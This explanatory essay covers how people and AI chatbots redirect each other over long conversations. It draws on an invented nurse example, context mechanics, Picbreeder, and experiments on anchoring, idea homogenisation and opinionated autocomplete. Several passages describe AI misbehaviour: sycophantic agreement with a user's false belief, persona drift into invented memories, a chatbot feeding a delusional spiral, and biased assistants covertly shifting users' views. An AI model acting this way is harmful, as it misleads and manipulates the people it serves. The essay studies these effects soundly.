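# How People and AI Systems Redirect Each Other in Long Conversations

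## How a conversation becomes a feedback loop

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what should follow the text so far. A *session* is a continuing conversation between a person and an AI system, which can last from a few turns to weeks of messages. During a session, the system's proposals may change how the person understands a problem, and what the person then asks for, accepts or rejects changes what the system proposes next.

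An invented example shows a very short feedback loop. A nurse in a small town has an offer from a city hospital two hours away, at 15% more pay. She asks a chatbot whether to take it and lists the salary, the rent and the shifts. She also mentions that her father, who lives ten minutes from her, had a fall last winter. The model compares the pay with the rent, then suggests, without being asked, that she may really be deciding how far from her father she is willing to live. She had not thought of it that way, but it seems right to her, and her next message asks which hospitals within half an hour of him are hiring. Her question and the list of hospitals the model gives her are both based on the new reading, and after two messages the city job has dropped out of the conversation.

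The nurse's *interpretive frame* changed during the conversation. An interpretive frame is the set of assumptions, categories and questions a person uses to decide what an output means and what matters in it. The system's remark about her father was *exploration*, in which the system produces possibilities the person did not specify, such as ideas, variants, hypotheses or readings. Her request for nearby hospitals was *steering*, in which a person redirects the system by choosing, rejecting, rephrasing or stating what they value. *Coupling* means that each side's next move depends on the other's previous moves. The exchange does not show whether the system's reading caught what really troubled her or made too much of a detail she happened to mention.

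### Why a model with fixed weights can change course

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. According to Transformer's magazine article *Teaching AI to learn*, a frontier model's weights stay fixed once a company deploys it, so a user's praise during a chat does not alter them. From one reply to the next, only the *context* changes. This is the text a language model reads before each reply, made up of the conversation so far, instructions, and any stored notes about the user.

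Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a cycle in which the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the next turn's input. By default, the API does not carry the conversation over between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request, and adds that they can write the assistant's earlier turns themselves instead of using Claude's replies. A beta feature lets the server store the messages instead of the developer. OpenAI likewise describes each text request to its models as independent and stateless, and it still bills all the earlier text as input when developers chain responses together.

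When the nurse sends her second message, the model processes her first one again, along with its own remark about her father. A reply about distance is now much more likely than it was at the start, even though nobody has retrained the model.

Current Claude models can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows, and notes that chat interfaces may drop the oldest text first. Long sessions can also go through compaction, in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains. Either process can affect the loop. If the nurse's original question is lost while later messages about her father remain, the model works within the new frame and has no record of the old one.

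Unlike the model, the nurse learns from the conversation. She may go to bed thinking about her father, call him in the morning and come back with a firmer view than she had when she closed the window. Deleting the session removes the model's side of the exchange but leaves hers intact. According to MIT News, a deployed model does not carry what a user told it into the next conversation. Several products work around this by storing notes and feeding them back in. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. These notes add to the model's context without changing its weights.

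For now, a session changes an ordinary chatbot's behaviour through the context. Continual learning, a research aim, may change that by letting models keep training while in use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a user's acceptances, rejections and corrections would then update the model's weights. Engram (2026), a start-up, already claims to train models that form a continuously improving memory for each customer.

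In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far context alone can move a model. They asked a model a question, had it do something that filled its context, and then asked the question again. After two models debated safety queries and moral dilemmas for ten rounds, the shift rate in stated beliefs was 54.7% for GPT-5 and 24.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the other model instead pressed one side by supplying information, the rates were 72.7% and 27.2%. Reading without an opponent had a smaller effect. The largest shift on political questions after reading long texts was 27.2%, for Grok 4, and when models did their own web research, no shift in stated belief exceeded 11%. The researchers also tracked the models' actions by giving them tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance. Under persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated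 beliefs moved within the first rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation lengthened.

The researchers tested models from 2025, instructed another language model to persuade them, and picked safety queries on which the paired models already disagreed. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a typical user affects a current model. They do show that text in the context can reverse a model's stated position without changing its weights.

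### A new question, a new answer, a new priority

Asking the same question before and after is a good way to detect a changed answer, but it would have missed most of what happened to the nurse, because her question changed.

Her frame changed when she stopped asking whether the job was worth the move and started asking how to stay near her father. Her answer to a survey question about the city offer might not have changed at all. If the model had instead pointed out that city rent would use up the pay rise, and she had gone from leaning towards the job to leaning against it, her opinion would have changed while she was still asking whether the job was worth the move.

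A changed value priority differs from both. Suppose she had always weighed both money and closeness to family, with money first, and the conversation led her to put closeness first. She could still be asking whether to take the job, with the same facts in front of her. The three changes often occur together, since a new frame tends to draw attention to some considerations and away from others. But an experiment that measures one of them doesn't show whether the others occurred.

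### Anchoring, sycophancy and their neighbours

*Anchoring* is the influence of a value or idea seen first on later judgements. If the model's first reply guesses that rent in a city is 1,100 a month, and the nurse later budgets close to that although the listings she finds run from 900 to 1,600, she has anchored on that guess. This can happen even if the model wasn't trying to please anyone and its guess was reasonable.

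*Sycophancy* acts on the model. It is the tendency to give the answer the model predicts the user wants instead of the accurate or warranted one, and training on human approval can strengthen it. Suppose the nurse writes that she is sure her pension carries over to the new employer, but under the contract she pasted in, it does not. A reply that agrees with her is sycophantic.

*Mirroring* is a model's reproduction of the user's views, values or wording, and it can be harmless. For example, a user calls her current ward "the treadmill", and the model starts calling it that too. This introduces no factual error, but the word carries a judgement, which she now reads in the model's replies as well as in her own messages. Mirroring becomes sycophancy when the reproduced view displaces a more accurate answer.

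*Co-adaptation* requires both parties to adjust to each other as they talk. For example, by the second week, a user comparing hospital jobs types only a hospital's name because she has learned that this is enough. The AI system replies with a short comparison of pay, shifts and driving time because she approved that format earlier. If she had shortened her messages but the replies had stayed the same, only she would have adapted.

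Longer conversations can also lead to *persona drift* and *delusional spirals*. Persona drift is a model's gradual departure, within a conversation, from its trained assistant character. After hundreds of late-night messages with the nurse, the model's replies might read like those of an old family friend, with invented memories of her father. This can happen even if she and the model never disagree. A delusional spiral is a run of exchanges in which a person becomes highly confident of a false belief that the chatbot keeps supporting. The nurse would be in one if she came to suspect that the city hospital had made its offer to separate her from her father, and grew sure of it as the chatbot kept pointing to more signs of a plot.

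### Four pathways

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) divides the influence of earlier messages on later ones into four pathways. A statistical model fitted to the chat logs of nineteen users gave positive estimates for all four. The pathways' names come from work on false beliefs, but the division applies to any content.

| Pathway | Name in Mehta and colleagues | In the nurse's session |
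|---|---|---|
| AI to human | Belief reinforcement | The remark about her father changes what she asks |
| Human to AI | Belief mirroring | Her request for nearby hospitals changes what the model lists |
| Human to self | Belief entrenchment | Having once written that distance is the issue, she goes on writing as if it were |
| AI to self | Self-consistency maintenance | The model's first remark, still in its context, makes similar remarks likelier |

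Coupling needs the first two. The last two determine how long each side holds a position without help from the other. According to Mehta and colleagues, effects accumulate when the influence of one message lasts longer than the wait for the next message of the same kind. If the influence fades sooner, the exchange damps out.

### When a push fades and when it grows

A little algebra makes a related point precise. What follows is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let h stand for how far the nurse leans towards the new reading, above where she would settle if left alone, and let m stand for how far the model's replies lean the same way. After each round the new values are

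h′ = a·h + b·m

m′ = c·h + d·m

None of the coefficients is negative. The coefficient a is the share of her leaning that the nurse keeps from one round to the next (human to self), and d is the same share for the model (AI to self). Both are below 1, so either side alone would drift back to its starting point. The coefficient b measures how strongly the model influences the nurse, and c measures how strongly she influences the model.

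Whether a disturbance survives depends on the largest eigenvalue of this system, which is the factor by which the slowest-fading (or fastest-growing) pattern multiplies each round. The eigenvalues are the solutions λ of (λ − a)(λ − d) = b·c. To the right of the larger solution, the left side exceeds the right. Setting λ to 1 therefore gives the test: with a and d below 1, the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and every disturbance dies out, exactly when

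(1 − a)(1 − d) > b·c.

If a = d = 0.8, the left side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With b = c = 0.15, the product b·c is 0.0225 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.95, so a push fades. With b = c = 0.25, the product is 0.0625 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.05, so the push grows. Here is the nurse's leaning h after a single push of size 1 on her side, with the uncoupled case for comparison.

| Round | b = c = 0 | b = c = 0.15 | b = c = 0.25 |
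|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 3.52 |

For the first four rounds, the nurse's leaning shrinks in every column, including the one where it later grows unchecked. Someone who saw only those rounds could easily mistake the growing case for a fading one. Coupling also makes a push that does fade last longer. At round 20, about a fifth of the push remains in the middle column, while almost none remains without coupling.

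Because b and c enter the condition only as a product, strong influence in one direction cannot produce growth if there is none in the other. A model that echoes everything the nurse writes cannot cause runaway change in her if she gives its replies no weight. Persistence matters as much as coupling. Raising a and d to 0.9 while keeping b and c at 0.15 makes the previously stable system unstable, with a largest eigenvalue of 1.05.

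The illustration leaves out outside evidence, such as a call from a sister to say that their father is moving in with her, or a second look at the contract. It also keeps the coefficients constant, although a real person grows more trusting or more wary and a real context gets longer. Finally, it lets h, the measure of belief, rise without limit, even though a person's actual conviction has to level off at certainty.

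It also treats pushes towards the truth and pushes away from it alike. This is reasonable, because coupling is not itself a fault and also lets each party correct the other. If the model points out that the nurse's pension does not carry over, the correction reaches her through b. If she replies that her father is planning to move to the city, that correction reaches the model through c. With either coefficient at zero, one party could no longer learn from the other.

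Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, doubts that correction works so evenly. The argument is conceptual and starts from an invented scene in which an exhausted user keeps refusing to write a work report, while the system treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. The system's inferences about the user stay in the context and influence later ones. When the user corrects an output, the uncorrected version stays there too. Yao concludes that correction can slow the drift but cannot reverse it without clearing the context or ending the conversation.

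The premise is sound for any session that keeps its full history. The conclusion needs more support, because the correction is also in the context and Yao offers no data showing that the older text outweighs it. In the persuasion runs by Geng and colleagues, later arguments frequently overturned a model's starting position, which gives some reason to think that older text often does not outweigh a correction. But those arguments went on for ten rounds, and a user may correct a chatbot only once.

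## Picbreeder and idea generation: people choosing among a machine's proposals

Picbreeder was a website, opened in August 2007, where people evolved pictures by picking their favourites from sets of machine-made variants. It is a very simple example of how a person and a machine can redirect each other. The software exchanged no words with its users. They influenced it mainly by choosing images, and it influenced them by showing them new ones.

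### How the breeding worked

Each picture came from its own small neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it for every pixel draws the picture. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that the networks combine a few simple functions. Sines and cosines produce repetition, and the bell-shaped Gaussian produces symmetry.

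A session had four steps:

1. The user starts from 15 images drawn by random, very simple networks, or from an image that someone else has published.
2. The user selects one or more of the images as parents.
3. The program makes 15 new images by mutating the parents' networks and, if there are several parents, mixing them. Mutations change the strength of connections and sometimes add new nodes or connections, so the networks can grow more complex.
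4. The user selects again, and repeats this until an image seems worth publishing.

Anyone could then *branch* a published image, continuing its evolution while the original stayed on the site. Branching mattered because people using such programs alone usually tire after 10 to 20 generations. The average image published on Picbreeder had evolved for about 20 generations in its final session and 151 across its whole ancestry. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

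Secretan and colleagues also let the program pick parents at random for a similar number of generations. The resulting images had some structure but didn't look like anything familiar. Mutations supplied the variety, but the recognisable faces, animals and landscapes depended on people choosing the parents.

### From an alien face to a car

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who created Picbreeder with his students, made the site's best-known discovery while using it himself. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, which credit him for the story, another user had evolved an image that looked like E.T.'s face, and Stanley branched it to make more alien faces. Over several generations the eyes moved down the picture until the image began to look like a car, and he then started breeding cars instead. A Quanta article reposted by SPE dates the episode to 2007.

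Stanley had been choosing the images that made the best aliens. When an undirected mutation produced one that looked like a car, he began choosing the images that made the best cars instead. His choices redirected the program in turn, because its next sets were variations on the car-like images he kept. If he had gone on judging the images as aliens, he might well have rejected the first car as a failed face.

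Picbreeder saved every generation of a published image, so its records show which pictures a user picked, but not what the user was looking for. The only source for the latter is Stanley's own account, which he gives in support of a general theory about discovery.

### The argument against fixed objectives

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Evolution of digital images offers insights into creativity and inspiration* (2015), Stanley and his colleague Joel Lehman concluded that set goals should not drive creative work. They point out that a search with an objective scores each candidate by its closeness to the goal and keeps the best ones. This is effective if every step looks a little more like the goal than the last. But the ancestors of one celebrated Picbreeder image, a skull, looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search for skulls would have given the dish a low score and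 discarded it.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by trying to evolve six Picbreeder images again. They kept the site's algorithm and type of network, but replaced the human user with a program that scored each image by its resemblance to the target. They ran the program 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

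| Target | Generations in the original discovery | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Each failed run went through about 4.5 million images, while the users who bred the skull saw about 1,100 along its line of descent. The successful runs also produced more complicated networks. The re-evolved crescents used about 20 functions on average, compared with 7 in the original.

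The comparison favours Picbreeder because Woolley and Stanley picked the targets after users had found them. The figure of 1,100 leaves out all the lines of descent that led nowhere, and no user had found the skull by looking for it. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch, and that users who arrive wanting a particular image often get frustrated. They argue that Picbreeder should get credit for regularly producing interesting images, whichever ones they are. That is reasonable, but it means the two kinds of search serve different purposes, and the experiment doesn't show that someone who needs a skull should stop looking for one.

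The method that failed in 2011 was evolution guided only by resemblance to a target image, and some other goal-directed methods do better. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that evolution towards a target image improves when the search also has to keep a variety of solutions. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks by reducing their error in small steps, works well if the network's layout is fixed beforehand.

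Woolley and Stanley think the argument applies to robot controllers as well as pictures, and they point out that natural evolution produced flight without aiming for it. Their best evidence from another domain is *novelty search*, a method Lehman and Stanley developed that rewards a program only for behaving in new ways. In mazes where heading towards the exit leads into traps, novelty search found solutions more often and faster than a comparable search for the exit.

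But pictures are an unusually favourable case for searching without a goal. A bad choice on Picbreeder wastes one click, the user can judge the result at a glance, and any appealing image counts as a success. A nurse who needs a job near her father can't treat an interesting job elsewhere as a success. Stanley also took up a new goal as soon as he saw the car, so his story supports changing goals during a search more than it supports having none.

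### What people's choices left inside the networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, went back to the Picbreeder networks to see how they produced their images. They took the skull network's layout, adapted it for training, gave it random weights and used gradient descent to teach it the skull. The two networks' images looked identical. The researchers then drew the output of every node in both networks as a separate picture.

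In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and carried through the later layers, and different nodes corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network didn't treat the two sides as symmetric until its last layer, and changing any weight distorted the skull without producing a meaningful variation. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a *unified factored representation*, because the network stores each regularity once and keeps separate features apart, and they call the trained network's a *fractured entangled representation*. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for the Picbreeder butterfly.

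The users' choices may be one explanation. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Picbreeder favours networks that produce varied, compelling images when changed slightly, while gradient descent rewards only performance on the target. A user who gets fifteen interesting variants of an image has a reason to continue from it, and one who gets fifteen smears will probably go back. Over many generations, people may have selected for networks that respond well to further selection, without seeing the networks' internal workings.

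The comparison can't establish this, because the two networks differ in more than human involvement. One grew by mutation from a simple start, while the other had a fixed layout and gradient descent adjusted its weights towards a target. Kumar and colleagues examined only three images in depth. They call Picbreeder a toy domain and don't claim that its search beats conventional training. They extend the finding to large language models by analogy.

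Earle and colleagues came closer to isolating the human part by rebuilding Picbreeder and having a vision-language model choose in place of people. Their main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro in six runs of 2,000 sessions each. Their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, includes a network that evolved this way to draw a skull. When they changed its weights, the image stayed skull-like but didn't vary in clearly nameable features, which places it between the human-evolved and trained networks. This is only one example, but it suggests that mutation and selection account for some of the orderliness without human taste.

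The larger difference was in variety. The model kept branching from the same few images and published dozens of near-copies. Earle and colleagues measured how widely each collection spread across a space in which similar images lie close together. The human collection scored 0.681, the model's 0.614, and a collection built from random choices 0.612. In one human lineage, the images went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The model reached a car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so its images were already car parts after one published step.

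When the researchers gave the model a pool of 1,000 personalities to draw on, its score rose to 0.665. However, 10% to 20% of those collections consisted of noisy patterns that meant little to a human viewer. The scores also depend on measures the researchers designed to capture what they found special about the human images.

### Staying close to what one has seen

Unlike a random mutation, a chatbot's suggestion usually arrives finished and plausible, and it reflects patterns that were common in the model's training data. Such a suggestion can help a person who is stuck, but it can also cause *design fixation*, in which people stay close to the examples they have seen. Fixation affects the ideas people produce, whereas most research on anchoring studies their judgements and estimates.

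*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports an early laboratory experiment in which participants saw an example design and then sketched their own ideas with AI-generated images, Google image search, or no further material. To measure fixation, the researchers counted how many of the example's 14 main features appeared in each sketch. They also measured the number, variety and originality of the sketches. According to *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), people who used AI images showed more fixation than those given no further material, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Some seemed to become fixated on the AI's images instead of the original example.

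Other experiments have had different results. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool meant to reduce fixation, calls the evidence on AI and fixation contradictory. It also cites older design research in which polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches. If that holds for AI images, their finished look may contribute to fixation, and rougher proposals might leave people more room to reinterpret them, as Picbreeder's blurry shapes did.

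### Better ideas, but more alike

Fixation happens to one person, but researchers have also pooled many people's ideas to see whether AI makes those ideas more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People working with AI produced more creative ideas than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86). Most of the studies didn't measure diversity, so there is less evidence for the larger effect.

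Part of the reason may be that models' own ideas resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. These models are old, and the wide range suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task and the comparison.

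*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from March 2026 that tested whether it matters when people get help from AI. Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to write four metaphors each, on subjects such as the most boring class they had ever taken. One group worked without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing and could use, change or ignore them. A third group wrote their own metaphors first, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain them.

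Dong and Yakura converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar it was to the average of the other metaphors on the same subject from the same group. Higher values mean the metaphors are more alike.

| Condition | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

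AI suggestions clearly made the metaphors more alike. When writers came up with their own metaphors first, the difference from working without AI was small and not statistically significant. But when the analysis included the explanations, this group's texts were also more alike than those written without AI. Thinking of an idea first seems to preserve variety in the ideas, but not in how writers word their explanations.

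Individual writers still had a reason to accept the suggestions. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing which texts had involved AI. AI suggestions raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by almost 5 points, and both groups' scores for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points. The novelty gains were largest among the weakest metaphors. A writer may therefore get a metaphor that is new to them and better than their own without knowing that many others got a similar one.

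This preprint studied very short texts and used a model from 2024. The writers could ask for new suggestions, but they didn't converse with the model, so their reactions didn't shape its next proposals. The result therefore shows how the model's proposals affect people's ideas, but gives little evidence about whether people could restore the variety by steering the model over a longer session.

Slowing the exchange down may help. *Peeling Back the Layers* (Goodarzi, 2026), a theoretical paper, cites a 2024 study of CoQuest, an AI system that helps people develop research questions. Delays in the system's processing gave users time to think about several questions at once, and outcomes were better than with immediate replies.

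When proposals and choices alternate over many rounds, it becomes hard to tell whose idea the result was. This problem arose in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, where participants described the health apps they wanted and an AI built working interfaces from their descriptions within minutes. Designers often use such prototypes to learn what people need, but a feature in the finished version may be one the participant wanted all along, one they came to want after seeing it, or one the model added and they never bothered to remove.

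## Biased suggestions and first answers: how an AI anchors a person's judgement

Perceptual judgements have correct answers, so a machine's influence on them is easier to measure than its influence on which picture someone picks or what metaphor they write. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested 1,401 people in a series of experiments, most of which involved perceptual judgements. In the main experiment, an algorithm learned a slight human bias, amplified it, and passed it on to new people.

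### A slight bias grows inside an algorithm

Fifty people each judged 100 sets of 12 faces. Each set appeared for half a second, and the participant said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each face blended a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so every set had a correct answer. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

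Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65.3% of them as more sad. The same network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when they trained it on the correct answers, so the network's design did not cause the bias.

The bias grew because training rewards a network for matching as many answers as possible. If the faces gave no clue to the answers and 53% of the answers were "more sad", the network would match the most answers by saying "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on random answers with that tilt, and it classified every set as more sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same tilt, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. The participants' answers were right only 63% of the time, so the faces were a weak guide to them, and the network could match more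 answers by favouring "more sad".

Another 50 people then judged 150 sets alone. Their answers were slightly biased at first, but the bias disappeared with practice, and "more sad" made up 49.9% of their answers overall. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the network disagreed with them and in 0.3% of the cases where it agreed.

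Someone who switches to the network's answer may simply trust it more than a half-second glimpse of twelve faces. Trust less easily explains the drift in people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same set. "More sad" made up 50.7% of first answers in the first block of 50 sets and 61.4% in the sixth. Anchoring usually refers to the effect of one value on the judgement that follows it, but here repeated exposure to the network's answers had changed how people judged later sets of faces on their own.

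### The same chain with people in place of the network

To test whether the effect required an AI, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people. They studied 100 answers from the original group, then judged ten new sets on their own. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original group's rate. Another 50 people then saw these answers, and their own judgements did not drift.

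In that comparison, the network was more biased than the people, and participants also knew it was an AI. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers ran two more groups of 50 with false labels.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" first answers, first to last block | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
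| Network | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 51.5% on average, no significant trend | 11.3% |

Both the source of the answers and the label on them mattered. People gave way to the same human answers almost three times as often when they believed an AI had produced them. However, the labels also implied different levels of training. Participants heard either that an algorithm had been "trained to perform the task" or that another participant had already performed it. It is reasonable to give more weight to a trained judge than to a stranger who has done the task once, so the implied training may explain part of the label's effect. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from a source one believes to be better can be rational.

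### An accurate algorithm helps, and people misjudge the influence

In another experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs for 30 rounds each. One always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by about 25 points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program's answer before they saw it.

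People's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program, while their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. The program that erred in both directions had no significant effect. In follow-up experiments, 50 people worked only with the biased program for five blocks and another 50 only with the accurate one. Both effects grew over time, and the first group's bias averaged 5 points, only about a fifth of the program's.

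Afterwards, participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot compared the two effects on standardised scales, found no significant difference, and concluded that people had underestimated the biased program's influence. The comparison is somewhat awkward because the biased program tilted people's estimates, while the accurate one reduced their errors. Perhaps more convincing evidence is that participants did not rate the biased program as significantly more influential than the one that erred in both directions, although only the biased one had tilted their estimates.

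The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Fifty people were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces, before and after briefly seeing these images three at a time. They picked a white man in 32.4% of choices before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The shift occurred without participants answering alongside the AI or discussing anything with it.

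### What the face experiment leaves open

The face experiment gives good evidence that repeated exposure to a biased source changes later judgements, even when people answer first. It is weaker evidence for a loop, because the network stayed fixed while the last group used it and their answers had no effect on its later ones. People influenced the network once, through training, and the network then influenced different people. In the nurse's algebra, b was positive and c was zero, so the participants could be expected to level off near the network's own bias. By the last block they were at 61.4%, still below the network's 65.3%.

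Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect in which small errors become much larger ones. Their experiment covers one round of this process. They did not train another network on the answers of the people who had drifted, or test how long the drift lasted after the session.

People can also resist in an open conversation in ways the face task didn't allow. The nurse can ask a chatbot where its rent figure came from, or tell it that she has seen cheaper flats. But a chatbot can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong figure, while the network could only output "more sad" or "more happy". The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

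### Does answering first protect people?

One common-sense defence against anchoring is to commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's. Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment gives this some support, because writers stayed more varied if they thought of their own metaphors before using AI. But the AI suggested metaphors in one condition and explained them in the other, so the order may not account for the whole difference.

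Everyone in the face experiment answered before seeing the network's answer. They kept their answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, so committing to an answer may have helped them hold on to it. Their first answers to later questions still drifted. Glickman and Sharot had no group that saw the network's answer first, so their results can't show how much worse that order would have been. A clean test would give two groups the same questions and AI answers, and change only the order.

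The two results suggest that writing down an answer first may protect that answer better than it protects a person's general judgement. If the nurse writes down a rent estimate of 1,300 before seeing the model's estimate of 1,100, she can compare the two. But after forty exchanges with a model whose estimates are always low, the estimates she writes down first may also be lower.

The influence of a wrong suggestion can also depend on who reads it and how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Everyone saw the suggested figure first. Requiring some participants to correct any error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI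 caught more errors, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic did.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant that completes people's sentences is closer to a conversation, because each suggestion depends on what the person has just typed. It can also influence opinions, which have no correct answer. Later work builds on an early experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and a survey afterwards showed that the writers' own attitudes had also shifted.

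If writers accepted the assistant's sentences, their posts would naturally lean towards its side. The change in attitude is more interesting, but this experiment did not establish whether the interaction caused it or whether people would have responded the same way to the arguments in print.

In a study published in March 2026, Cornell doctoral candidate Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had participants write essays with an autocomplete assistant that favoured one side of an issue. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An article in The Transmitter reports that the participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) notes that, in this study, the interactive assistant had a stronger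 effect than the same suggestions shown as static text. People already meet AI autocomplete in Gmail, Google Docs and social media, as Williams-Ceci notes in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

The Transmitter reports that the shift in attitudes remained whether the researchers warned people about the bias beforehand or afterwards, and that most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Glickman and Sharot had proposed that greater awareness might reduce the influence of biased AI. This result counts against that idea, at least for short warnings about political writing. A warning about bias doesn't give writers the arguments that the suggestions leave out.

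In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) suggest why the interactive form is stronger. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session, playing back a recording so that participants could describe their thoughts at each point. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The writing assistant used a model based on GPT-3 and typically offered a suggestion after the writer had paused for two seconds.

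People often need more than two seconds to work out what they think. Writers began to ask themselves whether they agreed with the idea on the screen instead of searching their memory for one, and if they agreed, they elaborated on it. They felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything. But they were now answering "Is this true?" instead of "What do I think about social media?", and a person can honestly answer yes to a long series of one-sided claims. A list read before writing is easier to set aside and doesn't interrupt a half-formed thought.

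The logs fit this account. When writers saw suggestions on a particular topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after Bhat and colleagues controlled for text that writers had accepted directly. But part of the link could run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on the text so far. A writer already moving towards the topic of teenagers and sleep would be more likely to get a suggestion about it. The logs can't fully separate these two effects.

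The writer's sentence also shapes the next suggestion, which then shapes the writer's next sentence. The face experiment had no such feedback. But the researchers had instructed the assistant to take a fixed stance, so a writer could change the topic of its suggestions much more easily than the side they favored. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, and their biases are usually weaker and harder to identify.

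### When the person's number moves the model

The nurse can anchor the model as well. Suppose she asks what a one-bedroom flat near the city hospital costs and mentions that a colleague pays 1,900. With that figure in the context, the model may give a higher estimate than it otherwise would. This would differ from sycophancy, because she hasn't said that she thinks 1,900 is typical or that she wants to hear it. A number in the model's own earlier reply could have the same effect.

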